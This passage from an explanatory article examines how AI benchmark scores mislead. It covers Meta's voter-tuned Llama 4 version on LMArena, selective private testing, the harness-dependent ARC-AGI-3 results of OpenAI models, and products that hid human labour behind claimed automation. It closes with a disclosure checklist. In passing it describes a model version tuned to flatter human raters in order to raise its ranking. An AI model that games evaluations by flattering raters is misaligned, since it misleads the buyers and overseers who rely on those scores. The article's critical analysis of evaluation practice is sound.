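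Meta had named the version correctly, and LMArena's rules did not specifically forbid customized models, as heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* acknowledges. But Meta did not say that the results did not apply to the model people could download. The label "experimental" suggests an early or unfinished version, and few readers would take it to mean one tuned to please the voters.

LMArena published more than 2,000 of the comparisons so that people could judge the answers. The Decoder reports that they showed longer, more heavily formatted responses. In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduces, LMArena said Meta "should have made it clearer" that the model was "customized", and announced policy changes. It also added the public version of Maverick to the ranking. AiNews reports that this version finished below several older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

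Later that month, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reported a wider problem. A few companies could privately test several versions of a model on LMArena and withhold the weaker scores. Meta had tested 27 private versions before releasing Llama 4. LMArena replied that it had openly described such testing and that any developer could ask for it.

Private testing can raise a score even if all the versions are equally good. Suppose a company tests 27 identical models and chance typically moves each score up or down by 10 points (one standard deviation). The highest of the 27 scores will be about 20 points too high on average, which on LMArena's scale is the difference between winning 50% and 53% of comparisons. New votes after release would remove this error but not the advantage of a version that had learned to flatter voters, so LMArena also had to make sure that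 the ranked model was the one the company offered.

### One model, two scores on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games that do not explain their rules or goals. ARC Prize, the organization behind it, compares the number of actions a model needs with the number people needed. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% in one harness and 70.3% in another.

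The two scores go back to a dispute in July, when an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored only 7.8%. OpenAI found two causes in the official harness. After every action, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning. Sol could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plan behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest messages when the conversation grew past 175,000 characters.

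OpenAI then switched on two settings of its own. One kept the model's reasoning between moves, and the other, called compaction, summarized old parts of the conversation instead of deleting them. On the public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote a sixth as much text. OpenAI argued that testers should use these settings because ChatGPT and Codex use them. This argument has merit, since human players remember their plans between moves.

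The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared Sol's 38.3% with the 30.2% scored by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. But Opus 5's score came from the official leaderboard, which uses a different set of games. Without the settings behind its 38.3%, Sol had scored 7.8% on the official games and 13.3% on the public ones, so the public ones were evidently easier for it. If the settings had raised both scores by the same factor, Sol would have scored about 22% on the official games (7.8 × 38.3 ÷ 13.3), still behind Opus 5.

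François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, replied that a harness built for the benchmark was not allowed, but general settings available to every customer were acceptable. He thought parity might be a problem if each company used its own settings, but he could accept that "as long as the settings and the cost are clearly reported".

ARC Prize went on to test OpenAI's next model in both ways. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that its Standard harness lets any company's model carry forward notes it has chosen to keep. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning and uses compaction. GPT-6 Astra's results depended far more on the harness than on how much reasoning effort the testers selected:

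| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |

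With the adapter, the highest effort setting cost the least. A customer who chose low effort to save money would have paid about $4,000 more for the same set of games. In the Standard harness, that customer would have paid about $12,000 more for a much worse score.

ARC Prize published both sets of figures on the day OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra. The opening of OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gave only the 99.9% and did not name the harness. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* objected to this, but its headline gives the model too little credit. The harness let Astra show what it could do, but GPT-5.6 Sol had scored only 38.3% with the same kind of settings, on games that seem to have been easier.

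### What each number tells a buyer

The 100% score is more relevant to a company that plans to use Astra through OpenAI's own tools, with reasoning kept and compaction on, because it shows what is possible with those settings. The 70.3% score is more useful to a company that has its own simple software and wants to be able to swap one developer's model for another's. That score is still higher than the 48% that OpenAI estimated for the average human tester on the public games.

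The models also rank differently in the two harnesses. Faisal reports that Claude Fable 5.2 led in the Standard harness with 81.2% (earlier coverage gave 79%), while Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 49.8%. The summary table on ARC Prize's *Results* page has a single column for ARC-AGI-3, with GPT-6.2 at 100.00%, Fable 5.2 at 97.72% and Argon at 97.46%. A buyer who read only that table would put GPT-6.2 first and think the three were nearly equal. ARC Prize explains the two harnesses on its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, but readers have to know to look there.

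Neither score predicts how well a model will do a company's own work. ARC Prize cautions that the games have fixed mechanics and clear goals and do not capture how open-ended the real world is.

Other software can also raise scores. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Opus 5 completed every level with the company's open-source harness, compared with a score of 30.16% on the official leaderboard. The comparison probably exaggerates the gain, because Strands was promoting its own product and outsiders can normally run only the public games.

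Scaffolding built for a competition can do even more for a small model. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes a system that scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard of ARC Prize's contest, using an open model on a single graphics card for nine hours. Its agents test theories about each game's rules and save confirmed theories, rejected theories and reusable scripts in files. The score is higher than Astra's 70.3%, but Frieder designed the system for this contest and Astra had only a plain harness, so the scores don't show that the open model is better. Frieder credits the result to many design and training choices working together, and names the hardware, the time limit and what the agents could store, so readers can see what they would have to copy to get the same result.

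### People behind the software

Some AI products rely on human work that the company doesn't disclose. Presto Automation sold fast-food restaurants a voice system for taking drive-through orders and said the system eliminated human order taking. The US Securities and Exchange Commission found that the vast majority of orders needed human intervention. Presto settled the case in January 2025 without admitting or denying the findings. It agreed to an order against further violations and paid no fine, partly because of its weak finances.

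That April, federal prosecutors in New York charged Albert Saniger, founder of the shopping app Nate, with fraud. They alleged that he had raised more than $40 million by telling investors that AI completed customers' purchases, when workers overseas were secretly completing them by hand. According to the indictment, the app's actual automation rate was effectively zero.

Accuracy figures do not show this kind of help. If 95% of orders reach the kitchen correctly, the figure is the same whether software understood the customer or a worker in another country typed the order. But a system that needs a person for seven orders in ten needs ten times as many people to take ten times as many orders, and investors pay for automation to avoid that added labor cost.

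### What a useful disclosure contains

These cases suggest six things that a developer should publish with a result. ARC Prize and OpenAI between them published most of them for GPT-6 Astra's 99.9%:

| Item | What readers need to know | GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | What the model could run or call on | No code sandbox, which ARC Prize tried in a separate test |
| Added information | What the software told or reminded the model | Its earlier reasoning and summaries of long conversations |
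| Attempts | How many runs there were, and whether the score is the best or the average | The highest score from six effort levels |
| Cost | The price of the whole run | $18,817 |
| Human help | Whether people gave hints, corrected answers or did the work | None mentioned |
| Customers' setup | Whether buyers get the same model and software | General settings that any API customer can use |

The number of attempts is easy to leave out of a report, but it can change the score substantially. If a model solves a task on 30% of its tries and a tester allows five, it will succeed at least once 83% of the time (1 − 0.7⁵). The higher figure is useful to a programmer whose tests can identify a working answer, but someone who asks once and can't check the answer should expect 30%. The number of attempts hardly mattered for Astra, since its lowest score with the adapter was 96.7%.

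Developers also need to put the disclosure where people will see it. Joel's warning was in an FAQ and Meta's was in a model's name, and most people who repeated the results left the warnings out. People can repeat a short label along with the score, such as "99.9%, best of six effort settings, reasoning kept between moves, $18,817".
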